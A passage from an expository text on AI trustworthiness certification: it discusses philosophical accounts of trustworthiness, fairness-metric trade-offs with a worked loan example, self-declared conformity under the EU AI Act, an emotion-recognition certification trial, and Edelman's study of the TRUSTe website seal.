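Simion and Kelp, who derive a machine's obligations from its function, develop the complaint further. They argue that even if a list correctly sorted every familiar system into trustworthy and untrustworthy, it would not show why explainability belongs on it or whether something else is missing. The list might only describe typical cases, and then it could fail on an unusual system without anyone having a reason to expect the failure.

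Simion and Kelp also object that a list may describe a system that is merely reliable. Lists rarely specify which items are supposed to supply whatever trust requires beyond reliance.

Simion and Kelp's alternative starts from two ways an artefact can acquire a function. Its *design function* is what its makers intended it to do. Its *etiological function* comes from history. Knives, for example, still exist partly because they have cut things in the past and this benefited people. A knife that its maker deliberately left blunt works as designed but is still a bad knife. Where the two functions conflict, they give priority to the etiological function.

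An item then belongs on the list for a particular system only if the system's function calls for it. A loan model should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know why they were turned down to improve their chances next time. Simion and Kelp think a tumour detector need not explain much to patients, because laypeople would understand little of a complicated diagnosis. This gives an assessor a principled reason to drop questions. Borg and colleagues dropped the ones about unhealthy attachment to the system, because a braking system is not meant to offer social interaction.

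But a system's function can work against the people who are supposed to trust it. A philosopher who replied to Simion and Kelp gives the example of recommender systems, the programs that choose the next video or post on a platform. Designers build them to keep people watching, and platforms continue to use them because they succeed. A recommender that fosters addictive use, or leads viewers to increasingly extreme content, can therefore fulfil both its design function and its etiological function, which makes it trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account.

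Simion and Kelp could answer that many designers also want to avoid polarising their users, which would make avoiding polarisation a design function too. The reply anticipates this answer by comparing two systems. One system's designers try to reduce polarisation but manage it only slightly, while the other's care only about engagement and achieve it. The first system fails at one of its functions and the second at none, so the second would count as more trustworthy when it should count as less.

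The critic would instead derive a system's obligations from the norms that *should* govern its role in a social practice, such as lending or medical diagnosis. If doctors relied on a diagnostic program so much that they could no longer explain a diagnosis to their patients, the program would become obligated to provide explanations. This approach handles the recommender better, but an assessor would first have to settle what those norms should be, and people disagree about that at least as much as they do about lists.

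The counterexample also seems to support the defence of lists. ALTAI includes a question on whether a system risks stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating its users, whatever its function. An honest team behind the recommender would have to answer yes, so the list would flag a system that the theory accepts, even though the list cannot explain why addiction matters.

Purves and colleagues offer a shorter set of conditions. A trustworthy system must be competent at its task and respond to the morally important facts of the situation in which people use it, and there must be public evidence that it does both. Requiring public evidence would change ALTAI the most, because an organisation can now complete the list without showing anyone its answers.

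### One word, several definitions

People who agree on the items may still mean different things by them. In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared policymakers' vocabulary with researchers'. They took 13 terms from the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and for each term read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited AI papers from 2021 that used it.

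Researchers used most terms in line with NIST's intent, but there were large exceptions. Nearly two-thirds of the abstracts with the word "bias" used it for a normal component of an algorithm, not for unfair discrimination. About half of the papers on "safety" were about using AI to make something else safer, such as a building site. Companies' usage differs too. Amazon's definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability" are nearly the reverse of NIST's.

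A comparison of NIST's definitions with the glossary in ALTAI turns up similar differences between American and European documents.

| Term | ALTAI | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system behaves as expected, even on new inputs | The system performs as required without failure, for a given time and under given conditions |
| Explainability | Non-experts can understand the system | Someone can represent the mechanisms by which the system operates |
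| Interpretability | An outside observer can understand an element of the system and find its meaning | Someone can properly interpret what the system recommends |

If the bank trained and tested its loan model in years of low unemployment and a recession then began, the bank could still call the model reliable under NIST's definition by naming a stable economy as one of the "given conditions". ALTAI's definition would make that harder to justify. Calling the model explainable could mean that a rejected applicant can understand it, or that the bank's engineers can describe its workings to each other. Readers of a certificate that used either word without defining it would have to guess which meaning was intended.

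### When the criteria conflict

AI HLEG expected tensions between the requirements, and wants organisations to record the trade-offs they make and their reasons. For the loan model, privacy can conflict with fairness. The bank has to say under privacy whether it keeps personal data to a minimum, including sensitive kinds such as ethnicity. It also has to say under fairness whether it tests for bias, which it can hardly do without knowing who belongs to which group.

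Fairness can also conflict with itself. Suppose the model flags some applicants as likely defaulters, and the bank wants three things to be equal across two groups: how often a flag is right, what share of real defaulters the model misses, and what share of good borrowers it wrongly flags. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017, in work on software that predicts reoffending, that these quantities constrain each other:

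FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would in fact default.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of good borrowers whom the model wrongly flags.

The identity follows from the definitions. In a group of N people, pN would default, and the model flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of good borrowers flagged, and dividing that by the total number of good borrowers, (1 − p)N, gives the false-positive rate.

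Now let PPV be 0.7 and FNR 0.3 in both groups, and let the base rates be 50% and 30%. (Real default rates are usually much lower, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Defaulters flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All applicants flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Good borrowers wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| All good borrowers | 500 | 700 |
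| False-positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A good borrower in group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B, although flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. Better programming alone won't remove the gap. If the groups default at different rates, and the model catches some defaulters and wrongly flags some good borrowers, then the groups must differ in at least one of three quantities: the share of flags that are correct, the share of defaulters caught, or the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged. If the bank required a false-positive rate of 30% in both groups and the model still missed 30% of defaulters in each, it would flag 210 good borrowers and 210 defaulters in group B, so only half of its flags there would be correct.

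ALTAI does not specify which quantity the bank should equalise. The bank has to say whether its definition of fairness is commonly used, whether it considered others and whether it measures the one it chose. One bank could equalise false-positive rates and another the share of flags that are correct, and both could truthfully answer yes to every question. New York City prescribes a measure for hiring software, the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. The prescribed measure may be the wrong one, but two examiners would calculate the same thing.

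### What checklists do in practice

Medicine has more experience with checklists than AI does. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, which had adopted surgical checklists as the province began to require public reports on their use. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

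The studies don't quite contradict each other. The Ontario figures are consistent with a modest benefit, and the 2009 study compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the list, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. The hospitals in the 2009 study joined a research project and had help introducing the list, whereas Ontario's had to report how often they used it and reported that they nearly always did. A team can complete every item without paying attention, which a compliance rate would not show.

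In a study published in 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The practitioners described fairness work as ad hoc and dependent on a few committed individuals. They thought a checklist could give those people some formal backing and prompt discussions that would not otherwise happen, provided that it fitted the way teams already worked and did not become box-ticking. The study is evidence of what practitioners expect and want, but Madaio and colleagues did not test whether products became fairer.

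Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried out a more demanding instrument than ALTAI, taken from the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The assessor estimates the risk in six dimensions, including fairness, reliability and data protection. For each relevant dimension, the assessor sets objectives, states criteria for reaching them, and records the measures taken. The assessor then checks for trade-offs between dimensions. Unlike ALTAI, the process ends with a decision.

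Autischer and colleagues applied the catalogue to RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam watches the viewer's face. A small neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film continues accordingly. They found a medium risk in four of the six dimensions and examined two of them. They judged that the system could pass on reliability with better testing and documentation, but that it needed much more work on fairness because its developers had defined neither the groups to compare nor a way to measure differences between them.

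Some of the difficulties came from the choice of system. Nobody maintained the software any more, so Autischer and colleagues could not ask for improvements, and they had to assume which version of the network the installation used. The catalogue caused other difficulties. It was slow to work through, contained near-duplicate questions and gave little guidance on how to answer them. It also relies entirely on documents, with no direct examination of the code. That suits companies with trade secrets, but a certifier who followed the catalogue exactly might learn more about the developer's documents than about the program.

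In a follow-up study, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the emotion-recognition software, used data with better demographic information, and assessed it against the catalogue again. Technical tests exposed problems that a review of the documents alone could have missed. The new version was more accurate and met the criteria for reliability and fairness.

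The catalogue clearly helped the researchers find problems to fix. Their positive verdict is weaker evidence, because they graded a system they had improved themselves and left out other medium-risk dimensions for lack of time. They call the exercise "self-certification", but in the ISO/IEC vocabulary it is a declaration.

### Reminder or proof

A checklist can be a useful reminder without proving anything. When a nurse asks about allergies before an operation, the answer can stop the surgeon from giving the wrong drug, but ticking the box on the form doesn't make the patient any safer. AI HLEG designed ALTAI mainly as a reminder of this kind and hoped it would encourage "thoughtful reflection". Radclyffe and colleagues praise it for moving the discussion from principles to procedures and for giving organisations a place to start.

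A mark is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy systems get it more often than untrustworthy ones. ALTAI has no obvious way to ensure this, because the team chooses its own answers and grades and nobody checks them. A careless team may even grade itself higher than a careful one, because it has not noticed what is missing.

Using the list as proof can also make it less useful as a reminder. A team learns most from the questions if it admits its weaknesses, but once customers can see the diagram, each admission may lose the company a sale. Radclyffe and colleagues expect that start-ups will not want to publish low scores, even where these are appropriate to their stage of development. They also suggest that a company with a high score could say after a failure that it had done everything anyone could reasonably expect. That would be a respectable defence if an outsider had awarded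 the score, but a self-assessed score is only the company's earlier opinion of itself. Radclyffe and colleagues themselves warn against marking one's own homework.

Buyers often have little else to rely on. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Ten said they had to take third parties' compliance on blind faith, and 11 thought companies relied too much on good faith and assumptions. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold across the industry.

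An organisation can make its answers more useful to outsiders by attaching evidence to them. For medical systems, *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* suggests evidence such as reports of simulated attacks to show robustness, or an interface that lets doctors overrule the system to show human oversight. For the loan model, the bank could supply sample logs, the results of the test with planted errors, and the false-positive rate for each group. An examiner could then dispute the bank's answers, which ticked boxes alone would not allow.

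## Conformity declared by the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns many subjects of ALTAI's voluntary questions into legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. One of the Act's purposes is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. For most high-risk systems, however, the provider itself confirms that it has met the duties. The provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

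The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and policing. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, and AI that is part of such a product can also be high-risk. The duties do not yet apply to either group. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

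A provider that has sold at least one unit of a hiring program before December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If an employer buys software in 2029 and finds no sign of an assessment, the design may predate the December 2027 deadline.

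### From the requirements to the CE mark

Suppose the bank with the loan model wants to use it on new applicants in 2028. Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, and the bank is the provider because it built the model.

The provider declares conformity with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these requirements are general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

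Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and then cites the finished texts in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume it has met the requirements unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits this presumption to the requirements the standard covers. Providers can also comply without a standard, but then they have to make the full case that their own measures meet the requirements.

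Only one such standard has been finished so far. The Commission asked for standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The finished standard, EN 18286:2026, took effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its design work, testing and record-keeping. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to showing conformity, especially with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The other standards were still in development in October. The bank therefore has a standard for managing its AI work, but not one for measuring whether the loan model is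 accurate or robust enough.

The bank then prepares a technical file describing the model, its training data, design choices, oversight arrangements and test results. The file must be detailed enough for an authority to judge compliance. The bank must keep it for ten years but doesn't have to publish it. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, and the 2026 regulation extends this option to "small mid-caps", the next size up.

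Under *internal control*, the procedure described in Annex VI, the provider then assesses the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The bank verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own technical file to assess whether the model meets the requirements, and checks that it designed and developed the model as the file describes. Annex VI does not require the people who check the model to be different from the people who built it.

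The alternative is assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, then continues to monitor the quality system. It can look at the training data, ask for more tests, and run tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It gets much more access than a buyer does, but if it is satisfied with the documents, it may never run the software.

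The type of AI system determines which conformity assessment route the provider can use. The European Commission's *Article 43* summarises the choice of routes for biometric systems, and activeMind.legal reproduces the conditions under which the provider no longer has that choice.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, justice | The provider, under internal control |
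| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Annex III, point 1, if the standards are missing or the provider applied them only in part | A notified body |
| Products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

For biometrics, the Commission can fill gaps in the standards with its own detailed rules, called common specifications, but these are late, according to the 2026 regulation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body. Some product safety laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the 2026 regulation, they can do so only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover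 all the Act's requirements for the AI.

At an earlier stage, a provider can also conclude that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, but nobody has to approve the conclusion before the system goes on sale.

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system complies with the Act and that the provider takes sole responsibility for the statement. The provider then adds the CE mark found on many products sold in Europe. If a notified body assessed the system, its identification number follows the mark. The provider also registers most Annex III systems in a public EU database, with a copy of the declaration. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance.

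Public authorities check compliance after the system reaches the market. They can demand the technical file and the training data, and also the source code if these are not enough. They can order corrections or withdraw the system. The maximum fine for a provider that breaches its main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The argument against self-declaration

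The bank's declaration is a first-party statement, and there is a fairly simple argument, with three premises, that such a statement cannot establish trustworthiness.

An untrustworthy provider can sign the same declaration of conformity as a trustworthy one. One bank may take a year to test its model on different groups of applicants, while another assembles a file in a fortnight. The careful bank spends far more on the work, but signing costs both banks the same and their declarations look alike. A mark is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy systems get it more often, and almost every provider that stays in the market will sign this declaration because the law makes it a condition of sale.

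The provider also gains from a favourable answer, because it can't sell the system without one. This incentive can influence the assessment even if nobody lies. If the law requires "appropriate" accuracy and the model falls a little short of what the team had hoped for, an approaching launch date gives them a reason to decide that the result is appropriate.

De Cooman (2025), in *‘I trust you because you distrust AI’*, quotes a 2008 decision of the Parliament and Council on EU product law, which holds that the manufacturer is "best placed" to assess conformity because it knows the design and production in detail. That is probably true, and a good reason for the provider to do the testing. But the provider's superior knowledge also makes it hard for anyone else to notice when its conclusion is too generous.

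The third premise is that whether a system deserves reliance depends on who relies on it. A loan model with a high error rate might serve well enough at a bank where experienced officers review every refusal, but not at one that rejects people automatically. Applicants also have different interests from the bank. A lender can absorb some lost business when the model wrongly flags good borrowers, but one of those borrowers may lose a house. The provider can report how the model behaves, but it can't decide for the bank or the applicants whether that is good enough.

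The Act partly allows for this by requiring the provider to state the system's intended purpose and give instructions to whoever uses it. The declaration states only that the system complies with the Act, and doesn't use the word "trustworthy". The third premise is therefore an objection to reading the declaration as proof of trustworthiness, not to the declaration itself. The first two premises are more damaging because they give a reason to doubt even the claim of compliance.

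In a 2013 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people and institutions should first be trustworthy and then give others usable evidence of it to judge for themselves. She considered the common aim of "rebuilding trust" the wrong one. Publishing more documents doesn't necessarily help if the intended readers can't follow them.

By that standard, the loan applicant gets rather little. She can look up the bank's declaration, but only authorities can demand the file containing the evidence for it. An authority could judge the evidence for her, but she would need some reason to think it had examined it. The Act does better in Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. The applicant can compare that explanation with what she knows about her own finances.

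### When is a false declaration too expensive?

Defenders of self-declaration can reply that a false declaration may be risky even if it is easy to make. Laptops, kettles and most toys are sold in Europe on the manufacturer's own declaration, and few shoppers feel cheated by this. If manufacturers expect inspections, lawsuits and fines, a careless company stands to lose more from signing than a careful one. The first premise, that the statement costs both companies the same, would then be false.

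O'Neill's lecture supports this reply. She trusts the shop where she buys socks because it takes them back without asking questions. By making itself vulnerable to her, the shop gives her evidence that it believes in what it sells. A provider that accepts liability for its declaration gives similar evidence, provided somebody can hold it to account.

How likely must detection be? Let S be what a provider saves by skipping the necessary work, L what it loses if an authority catches it, and q the probability that this happens. Considering money alone, the false declaration pays if S is greater than q × L, so deterrence requires

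q > S / L

Suppose that skipping proper tests saves a provider €300,000, and that the only loss it risks is the maximum fine. That maximum is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies and, under the 2026 regulation, small mid-caps.

| Provider's yearly turnover | Maximum fine | Probability of detection at which cheating stops paying |
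|---|---|---|
| €10 million (small company) | €300,000 | 100% |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million | 10% |
| €2 billion (large company) | €60 million | 0.5% |

Before the change, the company in the middle row risked €15 million, and a detection rate of 2% would have been enough. The figures are only illustrative. Authorities will often fine less than the maximum, while a provider they catch may also lose its customers and have to withdraw the product. On these figures, the reply seems to work best for large companies, and the fine alone may do very little to deter a small one.

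Lawsuits could provide some of the protection that a provider's own declaration does not. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover discrimination alone or purely financial loss, which are the most likely harms from a loan model or a hiring program. Victims of those harms would have to bring claims under other laws, often against the bank or employer rather than the company that wrote the software.

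The comparison with kettles is also limited because a dangerous kettle is easier to detect than an unfair hiring program. A consumer group can buy a kettle and show that it is dangerous by testing it against a published standard, and an owner will usually notice if it gives her an electric shock. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program sees only the rejection, and can't tell from her own case whether the program treats people like her worse than others.

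Evidence from ordinary products is mixed. De Cooman cites research by Larson and Jordan that found toy recalls were 9 to 20 times higher in the EU, where manufacturers mostly assess themselves, than in the United States, which requires third-party assessment. But recalls also depend on how hard authorities look for unsafe toys, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from self-assessment.

An outside assessor does not guarantee safety either. A German notified body certified breast implants that a French company was filling with industrial silicone, although EU law required medical-grade silicone. De Cooman puts the number of women affected at 40,000 in France and 400,000 worldwide. The notified body had concentrated on the company's quality system and documents, which is also where an assessment under Annex VII starts. De Cooman also points out that providers pay notified bodies and mostly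 choose which one to hire, so an assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. He still thinks notified bodies work better than self-certification.

The reply succeeds only if authorities inspect systems that nobody has complained about, since many victims will not know they have grounds for a complaint. Authorities would need staff who can test the software on new cases as well as read the file. The legal power exists, but the regulation that postponed the Act cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for the postponement. Authorities would also have to publish their findings. If they inspected a random sample of declared systems each year and reported how many failed, buyers would have some idea of how reliable declarations are.

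Inspectors would also need criteria that a declaration can clearly violate. They can prove that a bank kept no logs, but it is much harder to prove that its AI system's accuracy was not "appropriate" while there is no standard for accuracy. The bank's lawyers would presumably contest such a finding on that ground.

### A trial with an emotion-recognition system

In January 2026, Autischer and colleagues published the follow-up study, in which they improved the RIOT art installation's emotion-recognition software and reassessed its reliability and fairness with the Fraunhofer catalogue.

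The old design classified about 54% of the validation images correctly. Guessing at random among four emotions would get 25%, so on paper this looked mediocre but not hopeless. Then the researchers examined the probabilities behind the answers. On average the model gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27%. They also calculated the entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

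H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a model gives each of four emotions a probability of 25%, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.386, the highest possible value. The old model's entropy was 1.38, so it was barely distinguishing between the emotions, which the documented accuracy had not shown.

The researchers then built a larger network and added a third collection of photographs. The table shows the results.

| Measure | Old design | New design |
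|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The researchers' favourable verdict gives too much weight to some of these numbers. The two accuracy figures come from different mixes of images, so the gain may not be exactly 14 points. Higher confidence is also not always better. If the 78.7% is an average over all the test images, the new model's confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy. The researchers also switched to a training method that generally makes models more confident.

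The reliability target was 60% accuracy. Assessors set such targets themselves under the catalogue, so another team could have chosen 70% and failed the same system.

The fairness verdict is more questionable. Accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.9 points, which the researchers considered acceptable. But accuracy was above 68% for people under 70 and only 45.6% for those aged 70 or over. The researchers disclosed this and explained that they could not find more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for another use. This may be a sensible judgement about an art installation, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the gaps were acceptable in all tested categories. They also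 used another AI program to label the people in the photographs by race, sex and age, so errors in those labels would affect the comparison.

The tests also could not show whether the software recognised what people felt. A score of 68% measures agreement with the labels on the photographs, and a person can look angry without being angry. The Act's preamble mentions serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. The researchers also had neither the quality management system nor the plan for monitoring the software in use that the Act requires.

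*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* states that passing the catalogue does not amount to legal compliance, because the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard. The law is stricter than the title suggests. Emotion recognition comes under point 1 of Annex III, with the other biometric systems. Its provider may use internal control only after applying harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. No such standards exist yet for Articles 9 to 15, so a provider of this system would currently have to go to a notified body. The 2026 regulation did not change this rule (in Article 43 it replaced only the paragraph on regulated products), but it created a code, AIB 0203, for notified bodies competent to assess emotion recognition. Internal control could become available before the duties start in December 2027 if the missing standards are ready in time. The Act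 has banned emotion recognition at work and in schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, so the choice of procedure hardly arises there.

The exemption for older designs would let the provider of a system like this one keep using the old model without any assessment, if it had put that model into service before December 2027 and left it unchanged. Oddly, replacing it afterwards with the more accurate model would bring the system under the Act, because that would be a significant change in design.

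### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

The researchers had to decide for themselves that a gap of 7.9 points was acceptable. Providers will face the same kind of decision under Article 9 of the Act, which requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges it.

In a 2023 critique, the Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "acceptably risky". The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it, and the Act is meant to achieve this by having technical experts confirm that risks are acceptable. But the researchers reviewed studies of trust in public institutions and found that such trust depends on much more than risk. They conclude that the EU is overselling what the Act can do, and that people may end up trusting AI systems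 more or less than the systems deserve.

De Cooman also finds the idea in earlier documents. The 2019 Guidelines referred to preventing "unacceptable harm", and the accompanying assessment list included a question about whether developers could detect an unacceptable number of inaccurate predictions, but neither gave a threshold.

In the Act's defence, a law has to set some level of acceptable risk, since no useful system is free of it. A rule that required trust would be worse, because a legislator can't order people to feel it. De Cooman quotes Laux as accepting that institutions can enforce trustworthiness, unlike trust, for example through audits backed by sanctions. The objection is that the Act leaves the decision about acceptable risk mainly to experts, whereas much of the literature that Laux and his colleagues reviewed favours giving the public a say.

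Under internal control, the bank is the first to decide whether its loan model conforms. It could find that the model wrongly flags 30% of good borrowers in one group and 13% in another, write down why it considers this acceptable, and sign the declaration without the agreement of anyone in either group. For biometric systems, a notified body may also have to agree, though the provider pays that body.

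Harmonised standards could reduce providers' discretion by fixing how to measure such gaps, or even how large they may be. The committees that write the standards would then make those choices, and their work is difficult for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had raised this with the Commission. Authorities and courts can still overrule a provider's judgement later, but by then the bank will have been turning applicants down for months or years.

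## The TRUSTe website seal and trust labels for AI

An outside certifier can refuse to certify a system, so its certificate should give buyers better evidence than the provider's own declaration. But the provider usually pays the certifier, and for most AI certificates nobody has an independent record of which systems turned out well.

Such a record exists for one older kind of certificate, the website "trust seal". From the late 1990s, websites bought these small logos and displayed them beside registration forms and on checkout pages. In 2006 Edelman, then an economics doctoral student, compared the best-known seal, TRUSTe's, with separate tests of how the sites treated their visitors.

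### What TRUSTe asked for

TRUSTe began as a non-profit organisation that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, helped to found. Its first members were reputable companies that preferred private certification to government rules on online privacy. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. It cited TRUSTe and a smaller rival, BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of local business associations.

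The two privacy seals cost about the same but differed in what they demanded.

| | TRUSTe | BBBOnLine |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | Required; the site certifies its own practices | Required; about three dozen rules on the policy and the site's practices |
| Business record | No requirement | BBB membership and a satisfactory record of handling complaints |
| Disputes | The site takes part in TRUSTe's "Watchdog" complaints process | The site takes part in BBBOnLine's dispute process |
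| Yearly fee | Up to $7,999 | Up to $7,000 |

Some of TRUSTe's rules repeated duties that sites already had. Members had to let people unsubscribe from emails, which federal law required, and encrypt credit card numbers, which the card networks required. At first, TRUSTe asked only that a site have a privacy policy, regardless of its contents. Neither seal limited how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer for download.

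TRUSTe's small staff relied mostly on members' statements and users' complaints. Edelman found reports of only two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet, a company that offered "free" gifts, and cleared it. New York's attorney general later showed that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in violation of its own privacy policy.

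TRUSTe revoked few certificates and rejected most complaints, which could mean that it was lax or that its members were excellent. Somebody had to look at the sites to find out which.

### Half a million websites

Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems tested websites. One typed a new email address into every form it found, used that address nowhere else, and counted the messages that arrived. Another downloaded each program a site offered, installed it on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups, attacks on the visitor's browser, and links to other bad sites.

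He combined these ratings with the certifiers' member lists and a list of more than 500,000 popular websites from a large US internet provider. He counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed SiteAdvisor's tests.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
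| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal therefore failed the test for an informative mark, since about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who understood this would have trusted a site only slightly less on seeing the seal, because almost 95% of TRUSTe's members passed the trustworthiness tests.

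There could be an innocent explanation. A site that collects email addresses has more reason to buy a privacy seal than a page of recipes does, and it also has more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman checked this with a probit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P(trustworthy) = Φ(a + b × seal + other factors)

Here *seal* is 1 for a certified site and 0 for any other, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the sum in brackets into a probability. With no other factors in the equation, a is 1.96 and b is −0.356. Φ(1.96) is 97.5%, the share of uncertified sites that passed, and Φ(1.96 − 0.356) is 94.6%, the share of certified sites that passed.

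Once Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and the type of its address (.com, .org or other), b shrank to −0.276. When he also restricted the comparison to sites with email forms or downloads, it shrank to −0.187, which is still statistically significant but only about half the original figure. Coefficients from different samples are not strictly comparable, but a fair part of the gap seems to come from the kind of site that buys a seal. Someone already looking at a registration form should use the smaller figure, since she knows she is on that kind of site.

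BBBOnLine did better. Only three of its members failed, when about seven would have if they had been no different from other sites. Edelman concludes that this seal had positive but limited value, and credits BBBOnLine's more detailed evaluation of applicants. But with so few sites the difference could be luck, and it was not statistically significant in any of his regressions. It is safer to conclude only that BBBOnLine's seal showed no sign of TRUSTe's problem.

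### Was the comparison fair to TRUSTe?

TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and SiteAdvisor looked mainly for spam and harmful software. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking any of TRUSTe's rules. The study therefore shows that the seal misled anyone who took it as a general sign of a safe site, as Edelman thinks most users did, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its own criteria.

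Edelman also cites a 2002 study that deals more directly with privacy, TRUSTe's own subject. Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon scored the privacy policies of 200 sites by hand and found that the policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified ones.

Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. SiteAdvisor was a for-profit company that rated websites for consumers, so it presumably stood to gain from a finding that the best-known alternative did not work. This is a reason to look for support that doesn't depend on SiteAdvisor's ratings. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a 2006 post announcing the results, offers some by naming four sites that TRUSTe listed as members in January of that year:

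- Direct Revenue made advertising software that installed itself without consent and reinstalled itself when users tried to remove it. It faced a lawsuit from New York's attorney general.
- Webhancer made software that tracked people's browsing. Edelman had himself often seen it installed without consent.
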